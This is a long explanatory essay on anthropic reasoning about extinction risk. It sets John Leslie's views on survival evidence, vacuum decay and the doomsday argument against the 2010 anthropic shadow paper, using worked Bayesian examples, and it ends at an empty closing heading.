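# John Leslie on whether humanity's past survival is evidence of low extinction risk

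## Why might our own survival be poor evidence about extinction risk?

Extinction risk is the probability that a species dies out within a given period. People estimate most risks by counting how often something happens, such as how many houses in a city catch fire each year. Nobody can do that for human extinction, because it has never happened. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, therefore used the length of time that humanity has lasted. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, and life on Earth for nearly 4 billion. Life has survived asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions in that time. It seems natural to infer that anything capable of causing our extinction must be very rare.

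Our survival is poor evidence about extinction risk because any species that looks into its own past will find that it has survived so far, whether its world is dangerous or safe. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) applied this point to an extreme case, vacuum decay, a hypothetical change of empty space to a lower-energy state that would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They wrote that our survival is compatible with vacuum decay sterilising the typical cosmic neighbourhood every 10,000 years, since Earth might just have been extremely lucky. In that case, we would have no reason to expect the luck to last.

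John Leslie, then professor of philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada, published *The End of the World* in 1996, a survey of what might destroy humanity, from deadly diseases to experiments in high-energy physics. He weighed these dangers in light of the doomsday argument, which holds that our place in the order of human births makes early extinction more probable than it first seemed. In *The end is nigh* (1996), an article that appeared shortly before the book, he wrote that he had raised his estimate of the risk over five centuries from about 5% to 40%. A person could accept the doomsday argument, which concerns when we live, without accepting the puzzle about survival, which concerns what our ancestors lived through, or vice versa.

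### Observation selection effects

Bostrom (2002) opens *Anthropic Bias*, a book on this kind of reasoning, with an example about a fishing net. You catch a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. That would be good evidence that the pond holds few small fish if the net took fish at random, but if small fish can swim through the mesh, the catch is no guide to how many there are. The example goes back to Arthur Eddington in 1939, and Leslie discussed it extensively in 1989, as *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes.

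Another of Bostrom's examples is closer to the case of survival. Studies comparing the returns on shares and bonds rely on the American and British stock exchanges because those two have unbroken records going back more than a century. Elsewhere, wars, revolutions and currency collapses sometimes wiped out whole exchanges. An investor who looks only at the unbroken records will expect too high a return from shares.

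An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because evidence can be gathered only where someone exists to gather it. Unlike a bias that comes from a net or an archive, this one can't be removed with a better instrument, since somebody has to be alive to use it.

Some evidence about catastrophes is nearly free of this problem, because a disaster on another planet, such as Mars, need not have killed anyone on Earth. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of exotic "strange matter" in the past 4.6 billion years. Astronomers know this because the mass of such an object would still disturb the orbits of the other planets. Tegmark and Bostrom count this as evidence that such disasters are rare, though one planet's destruction might have triggered Earth's. Vacuum decay is an especially clear case of the problem because it would travel so fast that it would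 destroy any observers as soon as it became visible to them.

### A planet that must survive 100 periods

Bayes's rule, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, is the standard way to work out how far a piece of evidence should change someone's mind. It needs two ingredients. The prior is how probable each hypothesis seemed before the evidence came in. The likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* regrets the word, since in ordinary speech "likely" just means "probable", but statisticians have settled on it.) For two rival hypotheses, the rule comes to this:

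new odds = old odds × (likelihood on the first hypothesis ÷ likelihood on the second)

Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses towards the one that makes it more probable, and leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally probable on both.

Suppose observers can arise on a planet only after 100 periods, of any length, without a sterilising catastrophe. The risk per period is constant, and it is either 1% or 0.1%. The planet's chance of surviving all 100 periods is about 0.37 (0.99^100) if the risk is 1%, and about 0.90 (0.999^100) if it is 0.1%. Survival is therefore about 2.5 times as probable on the lower risk. If the planet survives, someone who began with even odds should favour the lower risk by about 2.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 71%.

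Surviving one period favours the lower risk by a factor of only 1.009, and surviving a hundred favours it by a factor of 2.5. The result also depends on the prior. Somebody who began by thinking the higher risk ten times as probable as the lower would end up giving the lower one a probability of about 20%, which is more than before but still less than the probability of the higher one.

### The objection

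If the planet's own inhabitants carry out this calculation, a sceptic among them can object that the figures 0.37 and 0.90 describe how often planets survive, whereas the inhabitants could only have found themselves on a planet that did. Observers arise there only after 100 clean periods, so any observers are certain to look back on 100 clean periods, whether the risk is 1% or 0.1%. The likelihood ratio in Bayes's rule is therefore 1, and even odds stay even.

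Of a million such planets, about 366,000 would survive at the higher risk and about 905,000 at the lower. Astronomers on every surviving planet would find the same clean record in both cases. Bostrom imagines a similar survey, conducted by telepathy, that asks all the intelligent aliens in the cosmos whether intelligent life evolved on their planet. Every one of them will answer yes, however rarely life gets that far, so adding more respondents does not help.

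Snyder-Beattie and colleagues express the sceptic's reasoning as a formula. Let μ be the yearly extinction rate, t the length of the record, and τ a fixed time that must pass before a species can study its own past. Given that the species survived that long, the likelihood of a rate μ is e^(−μ(t − τ)), so only the years beyond τ count as evidence. When t equals τ, the exponent is zero, every rate has the same likelihood, and the record carries no information about the rate. This is the situation on the imaginary planet. If its inhabitants lasted another 50 periods, those 50 would count as evidence and raise the probability of the lower risk from 50% to about 61%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues regard a fixed τ as an extreme assumption because it rules out observers who appear early.

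The objection has considerable force, and *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) uses this kind of reasoning to warn about risk estimates. It can also be disputed on at least two points, one of which is the number of planets. Bostrom allows that the rise of intelligent life on Earth fails to distinguish between the hypotheses only if both imply that intelligent life would have arisen somewhere. That condition easily holds if there are a million planets, but if there is only one, a risk of 1% per period means a 63% chance that nobody ever exists to ask the question. The existence of anyone at all then starts to look like evidence for the lower risk.

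The other question is what the inhabitants have learned. They might say "observers found a clean record", which was bound to be true wherever there were observers. They might instead say "this planet survived", which could have been false, so the figures 0.37 and 0.90 apply again. Ian Hacking, Phil Dowe and Roger White took the "this planet" view of the parallel question about the origin of intelligent life, but Bostrom thinks it is the wrong way to understand the problem. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the sceptic's conclusion outright, because he holds that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have and not on whether we could easily have had different evidence. All of them can accept the arithmetic, but they disagree about which fact should go into it.

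Philosophers have proposed general rules for cases like this, where your own existence is part of what you know. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist in some chosen group (the reference class). Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you treat your existence as favouring hypotheses on which more observers exist. In the usual version, a hypothesis with twice as many observers gets twice the boost. The rules are compatible, and Ken Olum accepts both. Replying to Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA and think SSA correct only in certain special cases.

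### Three claims that people run together

Someone who says that past survival should not comfort us may mean that it is no evidence of low extinction risk, that it is weak evidence, or that it is evidence only about old kinds of danger. These claims rest on different reasons, and a person can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The sceptic claims that our survival is no evidence at all about extinction risk. This claim depends on the selection effect, and in its pure form the length of the record makes no difference. If observers needed 1,000 periods to arise instead of 100, 1,000 periods without extinction would still leave the odds even.

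The claim that survival is weak evidence needs no selection effect. Imagine an astronomer who watches the planet through a telescope from somewhere safe, and who would live to record its destruction. Nothing filters what this astronomer can see, so the plain likelihoods apply. How much the astronomer learns depends on how long the watch has lasted:

| Clean periods | Chance if risk is 1% | Chance if risk is 0.1% | Odds in favour of the lower risk | Probability of the lower risk, from even odds |
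|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.904 | 0.990 | 1.09 to 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.368 | about 8,500 to 1 | 99.99% |

A clean record is strong evidence of low risk only if it is long enough that a disaster would probably have happened by now if the risk were higher. Ten clean periods are very weak evidence, because a planet with a 1% risk per period usually gets through ten anyway, and the astronomer would expect to see them on either hypothesis. A thousand clean periods would almost rule out the 1% risk.

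A survival record can be strong evidence against high risks but of little use for telling low ones apart. Surviving a hundred periods favours a risk of 0.1% per period over one of 10% by about 34,000 to 1, but favours 0.01% over 0.1% by only 1.09 to 1. This is why Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an upper bound on the natural extinction rate and no best estimate. Before any correction for selection, they calculate that 200,000 years of survival are a million times less probable if the yearly risk is 1 in 14,000 than if it is 1 in 100 million. At a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000, survival is only ten times less probable than at 1 in 100 million.

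The remaining claim is that survival is evidence only about old kinds of danger. Suppose that in period 101 the planet's inhabitants build a weapon that adds a risk of either 20% or 2% per period. The weapon did not exist during the first 100 periods, so the planet's chance of surviving them was the same in both cases. The likelihood ratio is again 1, but this time it would also be 1 for the astronomer with the telescope. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore say that their limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes does not in general cover human-made disasters such as nuclear annihilation or extinction through engineered microorganisms. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say much the same about their bound, and they suspect that the human-made risks are larger.

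Some dangers that seem new are partly or wholly old. Particle accelerators are new, but cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in nature. Tegmark and Bostrom cite a safety report which concluded that, if such collisions could trigger a disaster at all, natural ones would do so at least a thousand times as often as accelerators. A low natural rate therefore implies an even lower rate for accelerators. Disease is a mixed case, since modern travel could spread a natural infection much further than in the past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that humanity's survival record still limits how high a plausible estimate of this risk can be. Anyone who thinks that a natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year must also think that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk at least 14 times, or 870 times on their least cautious bound.

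## What did Leslie say about past survival?

Leslie thought that humanity's past survival might have depended a good deal on luck. In 1994, two years before *The End of the World*, he criticised two physicists for overlooking this when they argued that particle accelerators were safe. It is unconfirmed whether the book repeats this criticism, so his articles are the best guide to his views on survival.

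In his 1994 article *Anthropic Prediction*, Leslie suggests that intelligent life may need a long run of luck. If only one planet had a stable enough climate, and escaped violent comet impacts for long enough, for intelligence to evolve, we would be on that planet. Leslie was explaining why intelligent life might be rare even in ideal places, and he drew no conclusion about future impacts, but a sceptic about survival could use the same reasoning.

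### Cosmic rays and the vacuum

Leslie compares vacuum decay to a ball being knocked out of a hollow on a hillside and rolling down. Physicists call a state metastable if, like the ball in the hollow, it lasts until something disturbs it enough. If the space around us is metastable, a violent enough collision between particles might start the decay by creating a tiny bubble of lower-energy space. In *How stable is our vacuum?*, Hut and Rees (1983) concluded that the chance of a new particle accelerator setting this off was "completely negligible", because more violent collisions had already happened in nature without doing any harm.

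The collisions involve cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space. Some hit the Earth's atmosphere, and Hut, in *Vacuum Stability*, puts the energy of those collisions at up to a million GeV. (A GeV, or gigaelectronvolt, is roughly the energy in the mass of one proton.) A million GeV was about a thousand times what accelerators could reach when he wrote, but he thought later machines might exceed it this century, so collisions in the atmosphere don't leave much of a safety margin.

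A head-on collision between two cosmic rays releases far more usable energy than a cosmic ray hitting a stationary target, because less of the energy goes into carrying the debris forwards. Such collisions are so rare that Hut and Rees had to consider our whole past light cone, the region of space and time from which light could have reached us. They estimated that about 100,000 collisions at 10^11 GeV or more had happened there.

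Taken at face value, this is strong evidence. Suppose each of these collisions had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting vacuum decay. The chance of surviving all 100,000 would be about 0.005%. If the chance per collision were 1 in a million, the chance of surviving them all would be about 90%. Our survival would be about 20,000 times as likely at the lower figure.

Leslie objected that nobody could have observed the other outcome. A bubble that began anywhere in our past light cone would have prevented our existence. Our existence therefore guarantees that the cone contains no disastrous collision, even if most regions of that size contain many. "A possible anthropic selection effect has been disregarded", he wrote. If he was right, the odds of 20,000 to 1 shrink to even odds. The objection would also apply to Hut and Rees's remark that space is unlikely to decay spontaneously because it has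 already lasted 10 billion years, though Leslie did not discuss that remark. In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom made the same point about many earlier safety arguments and thanked Leslie, among others, for comments on their paper. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom criticised Hut and Rees in 2010.

Leslie called the selection effect "possible" but did not say that survival is no evidence at all. He used the effect to argue for a wider safety margin, with experimenters staying well below the energies of cosmic rays. He also had a reason for caution that does not depend on the selection effect. A bubble that starts out too small might shrink and vanish. Accelerators produce so many collisions that further particles might arrive in time to help the bubble grow, which is less likely in open space. In that case, natural collisions would be a poor guide to artificial ones.

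He thought a similar selection effect might explain why we have never detected an advanced alien civilisation. Perhaps such civilisations nearly always carry out a disastrous high-energy experiment soon after they develop the technology. The bubble would have arrived everywhere that light from the experiment had, so no one would be left to see it. We could exist only where no such disaster had yet reached.

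Leslie leaves the objection out of the articles he wrote for a wider public. In *'Doom soon' scenarios*, Leslie (2002) says that the energies of colliding cosmic rays are "known to be safe", and that the accelerators of the day fell short of them by a factor of perhaps several million. In the 1996 essay, he also assumes that cosmic rays have never reached the energies needed for vacuum decay. This is hard to reconcile with the 1994 article, because if we would have found ourselves alive in any case, our being alive can't be how we know that these energies are safe. Leslie may have changed his mind, or he may have left a technical doubt out of a newspaper article. Either way, he remained worried about future experiments, which might use lasers to go far beyond cosmic-ray energies, and he wanted the authorities to enforce caution.

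In the 1996 essay, Leslie did question a parallel argument about quark matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Many people reasoned that if such a disaster were possible, cosmic rays would already have caused it. Leslie replied that cosmic rays would make quark matter only in tiny lumps high in the atmosphere, where the lumps could decay before they touched enough ordinary matter to grow. Lumps made in an accelerator on the ground might touch enough matter before they decayed. This objection is about physics. The natural events may differ too much from the artificial ones for the absence of a past disaster to be much evidence that accelerators are safe.

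Physicists still disagree about whether vacuum decay is a real danger. On average, the 20 experts surveyed in *Vacuum Decay* (2025) gave a 46% probability that our vacuum is metastable and, if it is, a 19% probability that sufficiently advanced technology could trigger its decay.

### The firing squad

One of Leslie's stories seems to support the opposite view of survival. In *Universes* (1989), he imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. The prisoner could say that there is nothing to explain, because he wouldn't be there to think about it if they had hit him. Leslie thought this was a poor answer, and that the prisoner should suspect the marksmen meant to miss.

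To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose five marksmen each miss one shot in ten when trying to hit. The chance that all five miss by accident is 1 in 100,000. If they have secret orders to miss, all five will almost certainly miss. The prisoner's survival therefore favours secret orders by about 100,000 to 1, even though he could never have observed his own death.

Leslie told this story to make a point about why the laws of physics permit life, not about extinction. If the same reasoning applies to extinction, people should not dismiss their long record of survival just because they could not have observed anything else. Their survival would be very lucky if the risk had been high but unsurprising if it had been low, so it would be good evidence of low risk.

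However, Leslie allowed for another kind of explanation. In *Anthropic Prediction*, he describes a bullet that hits a fly on an otherwise empty stretch of wall. You might suspect that a marksman fired it, or that many bullets are hitting the wall. Similarly, if there are millions of executions, a few prisoners will survive marksmen trying their best to kill them. And if there are millions of inhabited planets, a few will survive terrible dangers by chance.

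If we survived because the risks are low, we can expect to go on surviving them, but if we survived because there are many planets and ours was lucky, we have no reason to expect more luck. The firing squad example shows that "we couldn't have observed anything else" doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show which explanation survivors should prefer. Leslie also pointed out that many universes would not have made this universe any more likely to permit life, only made it likely that some universe would. That leaves the same dispute as on the imaginary planet, about whether the inhabitants should reason from "this planet survived" or from "some planet survived".

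### Our place among all humans

Leslie is best known as the main defender of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter thought of in the early 1980s.

In his 1996 essay, Leslie begins by saying observers must find that their own place and time permit life, even if almost everywhere else is hostile. Our place and time could therefore be very unusual, but he adds that we should not think them more unusual than they have to be. If 100,000 technological civilisations arise in the history of the universe, and the members of each believe theirs is the earliest, only about one in 100,000 will be right.

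Leslie then applies this to human births. Because the population has grown so fast, about a tenth of all humans who have ever lived are alive today. If humanity dies out soon, our position is not unusual. If it lasts for many more centuries at its present size, perhaps only one human in 10,000 will have lived when we did, and if it colonises the galaxy, perhaps fewer than one in ten million. Someone who follows SSA, reasoning as if picked at random from all humans, should find our position about 1,000 times more probable if extinction is near than if humanity lasts for many more centuries.

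Leslie's starting estimate for extinction within five centuries was 5%. Putting these figures into Bayes's rule gives:

(0.05 × 1/10) ÷ (0.05 × 1/10 + 0.95 × 1/10,000) ≈ 0.98

The risk rises from 5% to 98%, but Leslie stopped at 40%. To get from 5% to 40%, the evidence needs to favour early extinction by only about 13 to 1. The book's figure is lower still. In his Times Higher Education review, *Apocalypse sooner or later* (1996), Ronald Bracewell quotes Leslie as saying that the chance of avoiding extinction for five centuries is "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which implies a risk of at least 30%. Bracewell complained that Leslie only reported what he felt inclined to say, whereas an actuary would have combined the separate risks into one figure.

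Leslie's restraint most likely comes from the possibility that the world is indeterministic, meaning that its present state does not settle its future. He compares the doomsday argument to a lottery in which names, including yours, are drawn from a hat. There is a 2% chance that the hat holds ten names and a 98% chance that it holds a thousand. If your name is among the first three drawn, the probability that there were only ten rises to about 67%. But the number of names in the hat is fixed before the draw, whereas in an indeterministic world there may not yet be a fixed number of humans who will ever live. That would make it harder to say that we are early or late among them.

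Leslie had a partial answer to this. He wrote that chance events might be unlikely to decide something like whether humanity survives a pollution crisis. He also argued that anyone who calls a long future "highly probable" already assumes that chance is unlikely to prevent it. But in *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie accepts that the world is probably indeterministic and that this weakens the argument. *The Long View*, a 1998 review of the book, also notes that the argument makes most sense if the world is wholly or largely deterministic. Leslie does not derive the 40% in his essay, so its connection with indeterminism is an inference.

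The 98% is also too high because the calculation leaves out every outcome between early extinction and a very long future. Humanity might last six centuries and then die out, in which case people alive today would still be several per cent of all humans. If we give a 10% prior probability to futures in which people alive today are one in 20 of all humans, and 85% to the very long ones, the 98% drops to about 50%.

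Leslie's later figures are hard to compare with these because they cover a different period. In 2002, he put the chance that humans would survive for millions of years at about 80% before accounting for the doomsday argument. After accounting for it, he thought extinction would "quite probably" come before humanity had done much to colonise the galaxy.

In *Apocalypse not just now*, his review of the book in the London Review of Books, Greenberg replied that nobody picks us at random from all past and future humans, like a name from a hat. He also argued that forecasts of early extinction and of a long future both start from today. Whichever is correct, the forecasters are certain to be alive when they make them, so their being alive now is not evidence for either forecast. This argument is much like the sceptic's objection to past survival. Leslie answered that although some humans had to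 be early, you had no reason to expect to be one of them, just as somebody has to win a lottery but it need not have been you.

The doomsday argument and Leslie's objection to Hut and Rees are easy to confuse because both draw on the idea that observers find themselves only in certain places. A sceptic says that our past survival is not evidence about extinction risk, because every observer has a past without extinction. Leslie thinks that our place in the order of births is evidence, because that place varies from one observer to another. If geologists discovered that ten more large asteroids had nearly hit the Earth, Leslie might raise his starting estimate above 5%, but the 1,000 to 1 factor from our place in the order of births would stay the same.

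### Dangers without a history

Past survival is weak evidence about new kinds of danger, and most of the dangers on Leslie's list are new. Times Higher Education reproduces 23 entries from the list in the book, leaving out a few threats that Leslie traces to religion and philosophy. Seven are natural disasters, such as volcanic eruptions, comets and nearby supernovae, and disease is also older than humanity. Most of the others depend on modern technology or industry, including nuclear war, the destruction of the ozone layer, genetic engineering and nanotechnology.

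Leslie made a related point in 1994, that the Earth's climate may be stable enough when humans leave it alone but not once they interfere. In his 1996 essay, he described how greenhouse gases could warm the land and the continental shelves, which would then release methane and cause more warming. We cannot tell from the climate's long record of staying habitable how it would respond to a disturbance it has never had.

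By 2002, Leslie thought biological warfare was the most likely cause of early extinction. Humanity has survived every natural epidemic so far, but he worried about organisms designed to kill. He mentioned that Australian researchers had recently made, by mistake, a modified mousepox virus that killed every mouse it infected.

Some of these dangers do have a short record. When *The End of the World* came out, nuclear weapons had existed for about 50 years. If they had brought a 1% chance of extinction every year, humanity would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving that long. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 95%. Even if we ignore the selection effect, surviving those 50 years favours the lower risk by only about 1.6 to 1.

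## What does the anthropic shadow paper claim, and how does it differ from Leslie?

Ćirković and colleagues claim that estimating the risk of natural disasters from Earth's past tends to give too low a figure, and that the error grows with the deadliness of the disaster. They think the past is no guide at all to the risk of disasters that nobody could survive. Leslie raised that possibility for vacuum decay in 1994, but his article did not work out how large the error might be, or what happens with disasters that some people would survive.

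### A single catastrophe

The paper's central calculation comes from an earlier argument about alien life. In *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, Ćirković (2007) answered supporters of the "rare Earth" hypothesis, who hold that complex life is very uncommon in the universe. One of their reasons is that Earth seems to have had just the right amount of catastrophe. Mass extinctions made room for new kinds of animal, but none was bad enough to end life or keep it microbial. Ćirković replied that we can't tell whether Earth's history is unusual in this way, because any observers will look back on a past that allowed them to evolve.

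His model concerns one catastrophe, such as a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago. (On one speculative hypothesis, Toba cut the human population to around 1,000.) Let P be the probability that such a catastrophe happens during some period of the past, and Q the probability that humanity survives it. In the model, our existence is certain if no catastrophe happens.

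We could then be here in either of two ways. Perhaps nothing happened, which has a probability of 1 − P, or perhaps the catastrophe happened and we survived it, which has a probability of PQ. By Bayes's rule, the probability that it happened, given that we exist, is:

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

In Ćirković's example, which the 2010 paper repeats, the chance of a Toba-scale eruption in a million years (P) is 0.5, and humanity's chance of surviving it (Q) is 0.1. Among 1,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also live on all 500 planets that had no eruption. Of the 550 inhabited planets, 50 would therefore have an eruption in their past, which is about 9%, compared with half of all the planets.

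Ćirković divides the true probability by the probability given our existence, and calls the result the overconfidence parameter, η:

η = P ÷ [PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)] = (1 − P + PQ) ÷ Q

Here η is 0.5 ÷ (1/11), or 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues take this to mean that the real probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times our initial estimate.

If P and Q are known, 1 in 11 is the correct probability that an eruption happened in our past, but it is wrong as a forecast. The chance of an eruption in the next million years is still one half, because we don't have to survive a future eruption to be here today. As Ćirković puts it, we can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow even though we can't expect to find traces of one that happened yesterday.

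The model also takes P as given, but people on a real planet have to estimate it, and their own survival may be a reason to think it is low. Thomas attacks the paper on this point.

### When nobody would survive

The overconfidence parameter rises steeply as a catastrophe becomes deadlier:

| Chance that humanity survives (Q) | η if P = 0.5 | η if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
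| 0.01 | 50.5 | 99 |
| 0.001 | 500.5 | 990 |

As Q approaches zero, the top of the fraction settles near 1 − P while the bottom keeps shrinking, so η grows without limit. On the 1,000 planets, if nobody can survive the eruption, none of the inhabited planets has had one, however common or rare eruptions are. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust a probability drawn from history if the event would certainly kill everyone. They grant that this may seem obvious, but think that few people appreciate it.

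η can be infinite even when the risk is very low. If a wholly lethal event had a true probability of one in a billion, η would be infinite because it would compare that probability with zero. So η cannot serve as a correction factor for such events. It shows only that people need evidence from outside their own past.

The model also assumes that a catastrophe can only reduce our chances of existing, which is doubtful for the best-known one. About 65 million years ago, an asteroid or comet 10 to 20 km across struck Chicxulub, in Mexico, and most of the dinosaurs died out. Ćirković thinks a smaller impact would have prevented human evolution just as surely as a larger one. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that humans had a 10% chance of evolving after such an impact and a 1% chance without it. If the impact had a 50% chance of happening, then the probability that it happened, given that we exist,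 would be about 91%. Judging from our past, we would then overestimate how common impacts are.

Ćirković accepts this in a footnote. He writes that any observer must find that past catastrophes did enough to drive evolution along, even if catastrophes are typically much rarer than Earth's history suggests. So the selection effect can make estimates too high or too low. The 2010 paper's warning about underestimates better fits disasters that could only have harmed us, such as a huge eruption after humans evolved.

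### The shadow and the craters

Ćirković and colleagues extend the idea from one catastrophe to the whole of Earth's history. They plot the severity of catastrophes against time, from the planet's formation to today. Even a terrible catastrophe is compatible with our existence if it happened long ago, because life had time to recover, which seems to take tens of millions of years after a mass extinction. In the recent past, only milder events are compatible with our being here. The boundary between catastrophes that are compatible with our existence and those that are not therefore slopes down towards the present. The region above it is the anthropic shadow, the set of past catastrophes we could not find in our history because they would have prevented our existence.

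"Anthropic Shadow" illustrates how a catastrophe's effect on the existence of observers weakens over time, using other scientists' half-joking suggestion that some dinosaurs might have evolved intelligence. The Chicxulub impact would have killed any dinosaur observers. It would probably also have stopped new observers from arising two million years later, but it did not stop humans from arising more than 60 million years later.

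Ćirković and colleagues offer impact craters as a possible real-world illustration. In a plot of the size and age of the craters in the 2010 Earth Impact Database, the area for large, recent craters is empty apart from Chicxulub. The ages of many craters are poorly known, but the plot's general shape resembles the diagram. They point out that we could never find traces of a 100 km object that hit the Earth in the last million years, and that it would be a mistake to infer from the absence of such traces that these impacts have almost no chance of happening.

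This is true, but the plot would probably look similar without any shadow. Large impacts are rarer than small ones, and the recent past is short. If impacts of a certain size happen once every 100 million years on average, there is only about a 10% chance of one in the last 10 million years, so we should expect a gap there even if everyone would have survived such an impact. Erosion also removes old craters, and Ćirković and colleagues want scientists to correct for that first and then for the shadow.

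Detecting the shadow would require comparing Earth's craters with a record that does not depend on our survival. The Moon is an obvious candidate because its craters erode far more slowly. But in 2010, Ćirković and colleagues thought scientists could not precisely date a large set of lunar craters. Most of the Moon's large craters also come from an unusually heavy bombardment about 4 billion years ago, so they are weak evidence of the normal impact rate. Another option is to estimate the number of large impacts from the number of small ones, but it is unclear how small an impact has to be to be unaffected by the shadow.

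### Which dangers are affected

According to Ćirković and colleagues, the anthropic shadow lowers the estimate of a hazard if the hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, its probability is uncertain enough, and people estimate its frequency largely from records on Earth. Their examples are impacts, supervolcanic eruptions, supernovae, gamma-ray bursts and extremely strong solar flares.

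The last condition matters because astronomers can often study a danger without relying on Earth's past. An asteroid survey counts objects in orbit now, including any large enough to kill everyone. Astronomers can also estimate how often stars explode by watching other galaxies. Earth's history alone could not tell us how likely a black hole is to destroy the Earth tomorrow, but astronomers can make a good estimate from what is known about the stars around us.

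Evidence from other star systems can also show whether Earth has been lucky. Ćirković gives the example of Tau Ceti, a nearby Sun-like star. It may have about ten times as much comet and asteroid material around it as the Sun does, although it seems to be about twice as old. Any Earth-like planet there has probably been hit far more often than Earth has.

All this makes the shadow less important in practice. In a note, Ćirković and colleagues say that telescope surveys now matter more than craters for estimating the risk of an impact, though there is a faint possibility that telescopes are missing a population of large, dark objects. Tegmark and Bostrom went further in 2005, writing that there were already good direct measurements of the frequency of impacts, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, free from observation selection effects. Bostrom co-wrote both papers, and it is hard to see why all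 three hazards are on the 2010 list if he was right in 2005.

Supervolcanoes are a better case, because most of the evidence about past eruptions consists of craters, ash and ice cores on Earth, but the size of the bias still depends on how deadly the eruptions are. With P still at 0.5, if humanity had a 90% chance of surviving a Toba-scale eruption instead of 10%, η would fall from 5.5 to about 1.06. The 10% is an illustration, not an estimate, so 5.5 isn't a measure of how much we underestimate the probability of such eruptions.

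### The charge against the physicists

Vacuum decay is the paper's clearest example of an event with Q = 0. Ćirković wrote in 2007 that Hut and Rees made a "not-so-trivial error" by ignoring observation selection, and he and his colleagues repeat the criticism at greater length in the 2010 paper. In their account, Hut and Rees argue from the fact that the Earth and Moon have survived about 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays. If the natural risk of a disaster were, say, 10^−50 per year, even a tenfold increase from human experiments would be trivial. Ćirković and colleagues reply that the survival of the Earth and Moon cannot support any such figure for vacuum decay, since we would not be here if they had been destroyed. Their summary leaves out the collisions elsewhere in our past light cone, but the same objection applies to those.

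They accept another part of the argument, that natural collisions far outnumber the risky ones in any conceivable accelerator. This limits how much an accelerator could add to the natural risk, but it does not show how large that risk is. For that, they use Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate, which relies on how late the Earth formed.

They say that the 2008 safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the world's largest particle accelerator, made the same error, because it relied partly on the solar system having lasted so long. This criticism is fair for vacuum decay but less so for the other two feared dangers, tiny black holes and strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. The survival of the Moon and the other planets is some evidence against both.

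### How Leslie's arguments differ

Leslie and the 2010 paper agree most closely about cosmic rays. Both object that Hut and Rees relied on a past that observers were bound to find. But Leslie wrote of a "possible" selection effect, whereas Ćirković and colleagues call estimates based on the existence of the Earth and Moon "completely unreliable". Leslie also doubted that natural collisions were a good guide to artificial ones, since an accelerator might help a small bubble to grow. Ćirković and colleagues do not raise this doubt. They respond to the selection effect by looking for better evidence, while Leslie's response was to keep experiments well below cosmic-ray energies.

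The doomsday argument uses the number of people who have lived so far as evidence, whereas the anthropic shadow concerns the record of past disasters. A discovery about how many people lived in prehistory could therefore change the doomsday argument's result but would not affect the anthropic shadow.

Ćirković and colleagues reason from our existence back to the catastrophes that may have come before us, and then correct the forecast of future risk. Leslie reasons from the number of people born before us to the number who may come after us. The anthropic shadow therefore only removes a reason for confidence, while the doomsday argument adds a reason for alarm. If astronomers had surveyed every asteroid and found that none would hit the Earth for a thousand years, the anthropic shadow would give us no reason to doubt them. Leslie would still count our place in the order of births as evidence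 that something else might end humanity soon.

Ćirković and colleagues also differ from Leslie in concentrating on natural hazards, although they think human-made ones are more probable. They say we can rarely learn much about human-made dangers from the distant past, though physics experiments are an exception because similar events may happen in nature. Leslie was mostly concerned with human-made dangers, and he gives supernovae and impacts half a sentence in his 1996 essay.

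The shadow would therefore hardly affect Leslie's figures. An even chance of a Toba-scale eruption in a million years comes to about 0.035% over five centuries. Wrongly using 1 in 11 instead of one half would give about 0.005%. Both are tiny compared with Leslie's starting estimate of 5%.

### Did Leslie influence the paper?

Leslie published his objection to Hut and Rees 16 years before *Anthropic Shadow*, but the paper does not credit him with it. It cites *The End of the World* once, in its opening paragraph, as one of six works on the growing awareness of global catastrophes, and does not cite *Anthropic Prediction*. The paper refers readers to Ćirković's 2007 article for the model of a single catastrophe. That article also cites Leslie's book, but only on catastrophes that scientists understand poorly or have not yet thought of.

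The citations therefore give no evidence that Ćirković and colleagues took the argument from Leslie, but they don't show that it was independent either, since people can pick up an idea in conversation or forget where they read it. There was some contact, as Tegmark and Bostrom thanked both Ćirković and Leslie for comments on their 2005 paper. Leslie and Ćirković had also both read Brandon Carter, whose work on the anthropic principle in the 1970s and 1980s drew attention to this kind of selection effect, so each could have reached the objection from there.

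## Does survival count as evidence of low risk after all?

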